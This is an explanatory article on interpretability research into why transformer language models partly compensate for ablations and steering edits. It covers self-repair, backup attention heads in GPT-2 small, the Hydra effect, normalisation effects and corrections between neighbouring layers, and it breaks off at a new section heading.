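# Why trained policies resist or route around internal activation interventions

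## What an activation intervention is and where its effect can be undone

An activation intervention changes the internal values of a trained neural network while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers remove the output of one part of a network to learn what that part does, or control a model by pushing its internal state towards or away from a trait, such as refusing requests or flattering the user. In both cases, the effect is often smaller than expected from the edit alone, or it fades. For example, a component that looked important turns out to be dispensable, or the old behaviour returns while the push is still being applied. Researchers then say that the network "resists" the edit or "routes around" it. These terms describe a measured shortfall in the effect and don't imply intention.

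A policy is a trained network that maps observations to actions. A chess network maps a board position to a move, a robot policy maps camera images and a written instruction to arm movements, and a language model maps the text so far to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of component in each layer. Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head assigns weights to the positions available to it and brings over a weighted mixture of their information. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the information already in the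 vector at each position separately.

Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then it leaves the layer as

h + a + m, where a = Attn(h) and m = MLP(h + a).

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 0.5 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 1.65.

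*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logit is a sum with one term for each component, because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear. However, the model normalises the stream just before the unembedding, dividing it by a measure of its overall size, and the logit splits into these terms only when that divisor is held fixed.

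This layout makes a transformer easy to edit, because a researcher can add or subtract a vector anywhere in the residual stream. Every later layer can also add or subtract vectors there, so the edits are easy to undo.

### The main interventions

Ablation removes a component's contribution by putting something else in its place. Let A(x) be the component's output on input x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the common choices:

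- Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces A(x) with the average of A(x′) over many inputs x′.
- Resample ablation replaces A(x) with A(x′) for a single other input x′, drawn at random.

All of these methods remove what the component carried about x, but each also puts a foreign value into the stream. Li and Janson therefore distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that later computation needed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may lead the model to treat x as some other input, or may clash with the rest of the stream and produce a state that never arose in training. To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they replaced A(x) with whichever constant does the least harm. They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), in a task where the model must finish a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median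 component, the least harmful constant did 11.1% of the harm of zero ablation, 17.7% of the harm of resampling and 33.0% of the harm of mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information, so most of the damage from the usual three on this task was spoofing, which shows that ablation can overstate a component's importance as well as understate it.

Steering adds something to the stream instead. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, give the recipe: pick a concept, compute a vector that stands for it, and add that vector at chosen layers while the model generates text. A common way to get the vector is to average the activations over examples that show the trait, do the same for examples that lack it, and subtract. The edit is then

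h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. This is the most popular form of steering, according to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025). It is also fully reversible, since setting α to zero gives back the original model.

A researcher who wants a trait gone altogether can project its direction out of the stream. For a direction r of length 1,

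h′ = h − (h · r) r.

The stream's component along r is then exactly zero for every input. Zero may not be a neutral value, because the model's ordinary activations may be far from it. Zero ablation is harsh for the same reason. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this point and reports that the edit made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

The last of the standard edits relies on a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The autoencoder approximates an activation x as

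x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f(x) is a number, zero or positive, that gives the feature's activation on this input. Many features have a recognisable meaning. Clamping feature i means holding its activation at a chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ.

When the researchers clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping to around a hundred times the normal maximum typically left the model repeating one token. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that clamping did worse on average than adding the feature's direction, although clamping improved markedly between a 2-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter one.

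These edits differ in how much they depend on the model's state. Adding αv is open loop, meaning that it shifts every token's activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the trait is already there. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) contrasts this with a cap, which changes an activation only if its projection on the direction exceeds a threshold, and then reduces the projection to that threshold. With a threshold of 4, a projection of 3 stays at 3 and a projection of 6 becomes 4. Adding a constant −2 would turn them into 1 and 4, so it would also change the activation that needed no correction. But a cap depends only on the activation it edits, so it can't detect whether a later layer restores the trait.

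### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

We can tell whether later computation undid an edit only if we know what the edit would have done without that computation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the definitions of total, direct and indirect effects from causal inference. The total effect of editing a component is the change in the output when everything after the component recomputes. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components are held at their values from the untouched run, so that the edit reaches the output only along the residual stream. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the component keeps its original value but the later components take the values that the edit would have given them.

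One would expect the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a component ought to hurt the components that depend on it too. In practice the total effect is often smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect.

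Take an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. The researcher swaps its output for its output on an unrelated text, which does nothing for this token, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and later computation has made up three fifths of the loss. Had the logit fallen by 0.8, the same formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage, because later components did worse without the head. (For a head that was pushing against the correct token to begin with, the signs flip, and a negative number means repair.)

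The formula measures the size of the compensation but doesn't identify its cause. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is whatever a later component adds. In one version, the later component always cancels x (f = −x), so y is zero whether or not x is removed. In the other, the later component is a backup that adds zero while x is intact and u when x is missing, so y equals u either way. Removing x has no total effect in either version, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what the later component was doing before the edit.

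Rushing and Nanda traced part of this "repair" to normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model then divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution to the logit grows. They write that they first assumed models were doing this intentionally, but the word "repair" does not mean that anything in the network aims at repairing.

### Four places where an effect can be undone

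Later layers can compensate for an intervention within the same forward pass. This needs no feedback to the edited layer, because the later layers apply their usual functions to a changed input. One example is the Hydra effect, in which one attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is ablated. Another is redundancy, where a second path was already carrying the same information. Freezing the later components at their original values prevents this kind of compensation, which is how researchers measure a direct effect.

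The model can also undo the effect at later tokens. A language model adds each token it produces to its input before producing the next, so if steering has led it to write an irrelevant sentence, the next token depends on that sentence. This feedback makes mid-answer correction possible, as when Meta's Llama-3.3-70B returned to the user's question with the steering still on. A simpler route requires no feedback from the output. Attention heads at later positions read from earlier ones, so if the edit changed only some positions, they can pick up the unedited information from the rest. A researcher can separate the two routes by supplying the text in advance, so that the model never reads its own output.

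When a policy acts in an environment, its actions change what it observes next, so its later actions can undo an intervention's effect. For example, a steering vector might make an agent in a maze turn left where it would have turned right. The agent then observes a new square and chooses its next move from there. If it learned in training to reach the exit from any square, it will probably still get there a few moves late, even if no part of the network detects the intervention. Comparing the first action after the edit with the final outcome shows how much of the effect this feedback undid. Feedback can also amplify an error. A small mistake may move a robot arm into a position unlike any in its training data, where its next action is even worse.

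Finally, training can undo an edit. The feedback signal here is the loss, a number that scores the model's errors, and each training update adjusts the weights to lower it. If an intervention raises the loss and training continues with the intervention in place, the updates will favour weights that offset it. Unlike the other kinds of compensation, this one is stored in the weights, so it stays after the researcher removes the edit.

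The self-repair formula measures only compensation within one forward pass, so an edit that looks fully effective by this formula can still fail over a paragraph, a game or a training run.

### Survived, changed or broken

An intervention can leave the target behaviour in place, change it as intended, or break the policy, and these outcomes are easy to confuse when researchers rely on a single score. For example, if a researcher projects out a direction linked to refusal and counts only how often the model still refuses, a model that now emits gibberish scores as a perfect success. Steering a model too strongly towards a new skill can also make it too incoherent to show the skill, which can be mistaken for resistance. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by measuring general competence alongside the target behaviour at several steering strengths, since a vector that does nothing at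 a low strength may break the model at a high one.

A behaviour can survive an intervention without the network compensating for it. The vector may have little to do with the behaviour, or it may work but be only one of several ways in which the model represents the trait. Barez and colleagues point out that finding one direction that steers refusal does not show that the direction captures all of it. Showing that a network undid an edit therefore requires evidence that the edit had a real direct effect and that something downstream then reduced it.

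Breakage is hard to rule out because ablations can create combinations of internal values that no input could produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models were not trained to handle such off-distribution states and may behave erratically in them. An odd response to a drastic edit may therefore reflect the edit more than how the network ordinarily works.

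## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

According to Rushing and Nanda, researchers first discovered self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues wanted to list all the attention heads the model uses for this task. To check their list, they removed the three heads that seemed to do the final step, and the model performed almost as well as before.

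### The task and the circuit

In the indirect object identification task, a typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

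GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads, a subset of the network that accounts for most of the model's performance on it. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the remaining one. Some early heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Heads in layers 7 and 8 bring this information to the last position in the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".

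Those later heads are the name movers. They attend to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit. The three name movers are numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). They copy other names too. When Wang and colleagues passed the model's representation of a name through a name mover's weights, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

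Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model avoid confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed information about which name to output. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

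When they measured direct effects again, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They named the eight strongest that didn't already belong to another group backup name movers, and acknowledge that the cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly follow "John". The negative name movers' combined effect against the right answer also weakened, and the effect of head 10.7 became positive.

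*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal using zero ablation and a single sentence template, and measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

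(The heads don't add up to the total because other components contribute too.)

The name movers' direct effect was almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, yet removing them lowered that difference by only 0.28. By the self-repair formula, later computation made up −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of the lost direct effect. The backups account for only about half of the change among the remaining heads. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while the contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, rose by 1.16.

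Wang and colleagues guessed, but didn't test, that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero so that the model has to work without them.

### Copy suppression

The negative name movers turned out to have a job that has little to do with names. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and described its main role in three steps, using the prompt "All's fair in love and":

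1. Earlier components predict that the next token will repeat one already in the text, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love", because its attention goes to whichever earlier token the model is currently predicting.
3. The head lowers the logit of the token it attends to, so "love" becomes less likely and "war" more likely.

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated which tokens the head would suppress if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten most suppressed. When they ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

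Copy suppression produces self-repair automatically. In the intact model, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and push its logit down. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and subtract less from its logit. The logit therefore falls by less than the name movers had been adding, even though the negative heads work the same way as before. This counterweight explanation comes up again below for true-or-false judgements.

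McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair works this way by ablating the name movers and recording the change in every later head's direct contribution. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

The backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend to a name less when the name movers are copying it, and they raise the logit of whatever they attend to. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend to "Mary" more and copy it. The trigger for this change is only partly understood. McDougall and colleagues removed from the backups' input the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", and most backups hardly changed, so some other information in that output must be controlling them.

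Copy suppression also provides some evidence about the dropout hypothesis. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for this kind of repair. Dropout could still explain why the effect is stronger in GPT-2, but the two model families differ in other ways that might also explain it.

### More training on the task

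Training GPT-2 small further on these sentences strengthens the whole circuit. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned the model on 6,360 examples for up to 100 passes through the data. The logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes and 26.83 after 100. One backup head, 10.10, became a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers, which oppose the right answer, also grew stronger, which is surprising if they are seen as errors that training should remove.

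Chhabra and colleagues then ablated name mover 9.9 at successive stages of fine-tuning. Self-repair grew roughly in line with training time until it shifted abruptly. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads are responsible, but they describe the work as an initial investigation and tested only this one head. They also measured self-repair in logits, and the model's logit difference had grown more than sevenfold by the end, so self-repair could increase without the model recovering a larger share of what the ablation removed. The head was intact during fine-tuning, so the experiment didn't involve training against an intervention. Behaviour that returns after further training is covered later.

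### Finding the backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they happened to remove all the name movers together. A researcher who ablates one head at a time in the intact model would probably miss them. Gong and colleagues show why with a small example, which in simplified form is

y = q + (1 − q)b.

Here q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is removed, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. In the intact model, the output y is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing. The slope of y with respect to b is also zero, so methods that estimate importance from gradients miss the backup. Once the primary component is removed, y equals b, so the output depends entirely on the backup.

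Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice. It starts from a set S of primary heads that the researcher supplies, and scores every other head u by

growth(u) = E(effect of removing u when S is already gone) − E(effect of removing u from the intact model).

E is the size of the change in the model's output. Gong and colleagues compute it as the variance of the changes in every token's logit, weighting each token by its original probability. A backup head should score high, while a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

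The test used the three name movers as S and the other 141 heads as candidates, including the eight known backups. The score is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave 0.60. Ranking them by the effect of ablating each one after the name movers were gone gave only 0.76, because heads that had always mattered still ranked high. Ranking them by the second effect minus the first gave 0.94.

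The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Using these as S gave an AUC of about 0.40. Fixing the normalising divisors at their original values raised the AUC to 0.98, so the growth is not an artefact of normalisation.

However, when only eight of 141 heads are backups, a ranking with an AUC of 0.94 can still have many errors at the top. The top eight heads included just four of the backups. Some of the other four heads in the top eight may be backups that Wang and colleagues didn't label, since holding the top eight at their original outputs after removing the name movers caused a loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the eight labelled backups.

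Researchers can also find candidate backup heads without removing the primary heads. Gong and colleagues ranked heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, and got an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the small example, which concerns measurements of one head in isolation. Removing the primary heads remains the way to check whether a candidate takes over.

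The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. There are no labelled backups elsewhere, so Gong and colleagues measured repair directly by removing a primary set, holding one other head at its original output so that it couldn't respond, and recording the further loss. They did this for four primary sets, with three prompt forms each, and compared the results with growth scores from separate prompts. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so the score is a weak predictor of how much repair any particular head performs.

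They also tried eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, including versions of Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and S was the four heads most involved in detecting the repetition. In all eight models, removing S plus the ten heads with the highest growth did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing S plus ten random heads. But random heads are an easy comparison, and in three of the models, removing ten heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did more damage than removing the ten chosen by growth. The test also doesn't distinguish a backup from a head that was important all along, because removing either one reduces performance.

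### Why single ablations mislead

In GPT-2 small, testing heads separately underestimates their combined effect by about half. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the individual effects of the three name movers add up to 0.30 logits and those of the eight backups to 0.37, for a total of 0.67. Removing all 11 heads together reduces the logit difference by 1.30, because neither group can then compensate for the other. About half of the original logit difference still remains, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the right answer.

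Removing whole groups helps, but the researcher has to know which heads to group. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which a circuit is complete only if it behaves like the full model whenever the same parts are removed from both. Their 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed no serious mismatch. But when they searched for the worst case, they found that the circuit was still missing something, even with the backups included. Removing some subsets left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

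A researcher can test every subset of a small enough group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this with groups of 12 MLP neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each, in three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. Overwriting the 12 neurons with their values from a question about the intermediate step made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each switch the preference alone. This is not self-repair, because the neurons weren't compensating for a removed component, but it shows that a successful intervention on a group doesn't establish that the model depends on that particular group.

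## Removing layers and heads on ordinary text

Researchers found the backup name movers in one small model, using one kind of sentence. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind found similar compensation in a much larger model completing factual statements. A year later, Rushing and Nanda found it when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. Later work has revised parts of both studies, but most of the mechanisms researchers still discuss come from these two.

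### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, built to the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of facts. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. They used resample ablation to measure the total effect, and averaged over 15 alternative prompts because the result varied a lot with the choice of replacement.

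For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The two were also only weakly correlated except in the late layers, so removing a layer that contributed a lot to "baseball" could have little effect on the prediction.

To find out why, they measured the direct effect of every later layer again after each ablation and added up the changes:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it).

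Some of the compensation came from attention. Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation was named the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

The rest came from MLP layers. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the logit of the leading token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, the attention layers promoted that token less and the MLP layers lowered its logit less. These MLP layers offset the attention layers' promotion of the token, much as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small offset the heads that promote a name.

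In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Compensation followed the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance in compensation. That figure measures how consistent the compensation was, not how much of the loss it repaired. The slope of the fit was below one at every layer past the 13th, so the repair was incomplete on average. The relationship did not hold in the early layers, because they have almost no direct effect and act through later layers.

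The name "Hydra effect" fits early layers better than late ones, because changes in attention mattered more when the ablated layer was early. By layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from reduced erasure rather than another attention layer taking over.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout or any technique that randomly skips layers, so dropout can't explain the compensation here, though it is the obvious explanation for the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

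### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic edit, and Counterfact covers only one kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for most measurements they kept only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest.

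In every model, removing a head from the later layers often lowered the correct token's logit by less, on average, than the head's direct effect, but this varied a lot between tokens. For the same head, later computation might repair none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M had large direct effects, but they showed no clear correlation with how much removing it lowered the logit.

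Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", could hold, and that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that a fixed coupling between components explains self-repair, a claim the next section covers.

### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda traced some of the reduced erasure to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the self-repair formula gives 0.7. They call this anti-erasure.

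They looked for this erasure in Pythia-160M by ablating head 10.11, which sits just before the last MLP layer. For each of the tokens where that layer compensated most, they picked the neuron that compensated most. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct logit on these tokens, so measuring the whole layer would have missed the erasure.

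The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but in more than 40% of cases a single one restored at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 after the head was removed. The neurons responsible change with the text, though. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens, so deleting a short, fixed list of neurons wouldn't switch off this kind of repair.

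The ranking also makes the repair look simpler than it is. About 40% of the neurons in the layer changed slightly, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out. The contributions of the most helpful neurons can therefore add up to more than the total repair. In Llama-7B, typically only the top-ranked neuron was an erasing neuron to begin with, so anti-erasure can't fully explain the repair there.

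### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair occurs even when no later component changes its output. In Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP block take the same input, so the output of a last-layer head goes only to the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for these heads.

Let r be the final residual stream, S the number the model divides it by, and w the unembedding direction of the correct token. Leaving out constants,

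logit = (r · w) / S.

An ablation changes the head's output by ΔH, so the stream becomes r + ΔH and the divisor becomes S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (r · w + ΔH · w) / S′.

Researchers measure direct effects with the original divisor, so ΔDE = (ΔH · w) / S. Multiplying and dividing by S gives

logit′ = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE),

and subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

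In an invented case, the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, because the smaller divisor offsets 0.29 of the loss. A 2% change can offset this much because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's contribution.

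The divisor usually shrinks because components often write in similar directions. The output of a head that strongly favours the correct token tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. A replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to line up with the stream and restore its length. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

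Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, a figure they call directional. They kept only the tokens with the highest direct effects and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, because the raw shares were too extreme to average.

The effect on the model's output probabilities can be much smaller, because they depend on the differences between logits. In the example above, suppose a rival token has a logit of 12 and the head contributed nothing to it. The gap between the two tokens is 3 before the ablation and would be 2.5 after it without rescaling. Rescaling raises both logits and makes the gap 2.55, so it recovers only 0.05 of the lost 0.5, even though it raises the correct token's own logit by 0.29.

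This may partly explain why later studies that score one answer against another give normalisation a smaller role. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split self-repair exactly into weaker copy suppression, responses from other components, and normalisation. They used sentences with two names, like those in the GPT-2 small study. When they removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this and other components 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. In a true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues put normalisation's share at no more than 4.5% of the response they checked. But they replaced a neuron's value with its value on an opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as removing a head does.

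### Corrections between neighbouring layers

The experiments described so far all start by damaging the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers also partly undo each other's effects in unedited models.

They recorded what each layer added to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens and compared the layers by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer's output tended to partly oppose that of the layer before it. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned. As a baseline, they paired the outputs of neighbouring Llama 3.1 8B layers on different tokens, and the similarity averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033.

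The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. It was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Models learn it during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, and it began to appear by 21%. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 still show the pattern even though they normalise their activations differently from their predecessors, so Patrawala and colleagues conclude that normalisation doesn't fully explain the pattern.

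Two layers could write opposite things because they respond to the same input. To test whether the second layer reacts to the first, the researchers multiplied the first layer's output by different amounts before the second layer read it. The second layer's correction grew roughly in proportion to the multiplier, although it weakened at very large multiples. When they removed the first layer's output, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. This looks like self-repair, but they caution that it may be a separate mechanism, since such a state never occurs in normal use.

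The correction applies only along some directions. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the second layer responds to a small change to its input along each direction, where a response of −1 means that the layer subtracts exactly what was added. Along the strongest directions in the first layer's output, the responses clustered around −1 and +0.5, so the second layer cancelled some parts of the output and amplified others by about half. A small edit along one of the cancelled directions would disappear after the second layer.

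This mechanism can't be behind all self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks it and compensates strongly anyway.

### Less repair in larger models

The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same number of heads damages some models more than others, so they made the comparison at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead over the wrong one.

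The smallest model recovered about 0.55 logits and ended up slightly better than before the ablation. The largest recovered only about 0.12, leaving a loss of 0.38, partly because it had less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, copy-suppression heads cut the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. The other heads also compensated less in the larger model. In a second test with about 0.8 logits of damage, they offset about 80% of the loss left after the reduced suppression in the 410M model and about 9% in the 12B model.

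Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in Meta's OPT models. But McGrath and colleagues had measured about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, so size can't be the only factor. McGrath's team removed whole layers instead of selected heads, and used factual prompts and a different family of models. A repair rate measured in one of these settings may not apply to another.

### Why training might produce self-repair

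McGrath and colleagues suggest that duplicating a layer's function could help during training, although the duplicate seems to waste parameters in ordinary use, when nobody removes layers. If a weight update occasionally breaks a component, others could compensate for it. The researchers call this "natural dropout" and present it as an untested conjecture.

Self-repair could also be a side effect of the ablation. Based on the normalisation result, Rushing and Nanda suspect that many apparent repairs are uninteresting consequences of pushing the model into states that never normally occur. That can't explain the corrections between layers in unedited models. Gupta and colleagues also found compensation when heads were damaged but still working. They rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70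 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

A more ambitious explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss as a speculative framework. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Self-repair then follows without dedicated backups. Suppose the right answer needs a total of 8, and each of three layers adds half of what is still missing. They add 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. If we remove the first layer, the second adds 4 and the third adds 2, for a total of 6. Removing the first layer therefore lowers the total by only 1, even though its direct effect was 4.

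Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for this. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers started copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers normally remove it by copying the name first. They also found that head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributes less when they add its output to its input, as if the output marked the task as done. However, other heads contribute more under the same treatment, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

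The model also seems not to compensate for removing some kinds of head. Rushing and Nanda mention heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue repeated sequences, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. Repair is harder to explain in tasks that take several steps. In the name task, some heads pass the name movers information about which name to avoid, and it is not obvious how a later layer could supply that information before the name movers need it.

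The corrections between neighbouring layers don't fit the simplest version of iterative inference either. If each layer only filled in part of what was missing, neighbouring layers would write in similar directions, as in the example with 4, 2 and 1. Patrawala and colleagues instead propose, but didn't test, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which can draw on more context, removes the wrong ones. When the model processes "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next would remove all but millions.

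Late erasure may likewise correct for earlier excess. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025) proposes that a model's last stage of processing suppresses irrelevant features to settle the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues found that the right name's lead peaked partway through the network and then fell in the four smaller Pythia models, but was highest at the output in the two largest. They suggest that smaller models overshoot and rely on late suppression to reduce the lead, which would explain why they have more suppression to release when a head is removed. In four of the models, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but they didn't manipulate either one, so a third factor could be driving both.

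## True-or-false judgements in four models: active repair or a fixed counterweight

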